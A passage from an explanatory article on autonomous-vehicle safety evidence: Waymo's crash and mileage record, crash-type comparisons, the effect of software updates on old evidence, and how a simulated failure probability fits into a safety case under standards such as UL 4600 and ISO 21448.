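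Empty cars could account for some of the reduction in Waymo's injury figures, because a fleet of empty cars would injure fewer people even if it drove no better than humans do. But the airbag figures depend less on who is in the car and show an equally large reduction, so empty cars probably don't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

Few other operators publish their mileage, so most of their crash rates cannot be calculated. Jang compared the types of crashes instead. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. In severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind.

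Jang used a language model to sort the crash descriptions by crash type, and it was right in 74% of the cases he could check. For single-vehicle crashes, correcting its errors made the difference from human drivers slightly larger. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the reports don't contain enough information to measure the model's errors there.

These results also come mostly from Waymo, which accounted for 455 of 456 crashes between 2021 and 2024 under the strictest definition of driverless operation. Comparing crash types also can't show whether a fleet is safe, because an operator with ten times as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix of crash types.

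### What an update does to old evidence

A fleet's record combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo approves each release separately before its cars use it, so the 271.3 million miles are stronger evidence about the series of releases and the company's approval process than about the version on the road today.

Even at Waymo's pace, one software version has little time to build up a safety record. Waymo's total in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 262.7 million in June 2026, or about 15 million miles a month. One month without a serious injury would show with 95% confidence that a new version's serious-injury rate was below 0.20 per million miles, barely under the human benchmark of 0.21. Driving the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths would take almost 18 months, with no fatalities and no software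 updates that affect driving.

Developers can carry over some of the old evidence if they know what has changed. A corrected map label may leave nearly all the old miles relevant, while a retrained steering network could change the car's behaviour in any situation. Developers can run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios and look for cases where only the new one fails. They could also count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. At 10%, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would count as about 27 million, but no formula determines the right fraction.

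Waymo's crash record and release process are not evidence for or against Bayesian neural networks. Its public account of them doesn't mention a probability distribution over network weights. We can't tell from the safety record whether such a distribution would have prevented the remaining crashes, and the record doesn't make a good Bayesian uncertainty score more credible.

### Where a simulated probability fits in a safety case

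Waymo relies on a safety case to determine whether a system is safe enough for release. A safety case is a formal argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence for each part. It describes the system, explains the methods and measures used to test it, and gives the results. Waymo says that its crash statistics don't determine whether a system is safe enough for release, but they serve as a check on the process afterward.

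Safety standards take a similar approach. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't set a minimum number of test miles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a scene. It requires developers to look for unknown dangerous scenarios as well as test the known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 covers risks from machine learning in road vehicles, including risks from the training data. The UN regulation on automated driving systems combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, physical tests and monitoring after release.

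A simulated safety probability can support one claim within such an argument. Suppose a developer accepts 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about the human benchmark, and reserves a tenth of this for roundabouts. If the car meets a roundabout every five miles, it passes 200,000 of them in a million miles, so the limit for each is

$$\frac{0.02}{200{,}000}=10^{-7}.$$

The developer could support this one-in-ten-million target with 30 million failure-free runs or with a rare-event method. The safety case would also need evidence that the simulator is accurate enough, that the runs contain the right mix of weather and traffic, and that the tested software is the version in the car.

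The Oxford controller fitted by variational inference left its lane in 9% of runs, 900,000 times the limit, although most lane departures would not seriously injure anyone. A developer could use that result to justify collecting more training data or keeping the car away from roundabouts. The warning system would support a separate claim, that the car slows down or stops before its uncertainty leads to a crash, and that claim needs its own limit and runs.
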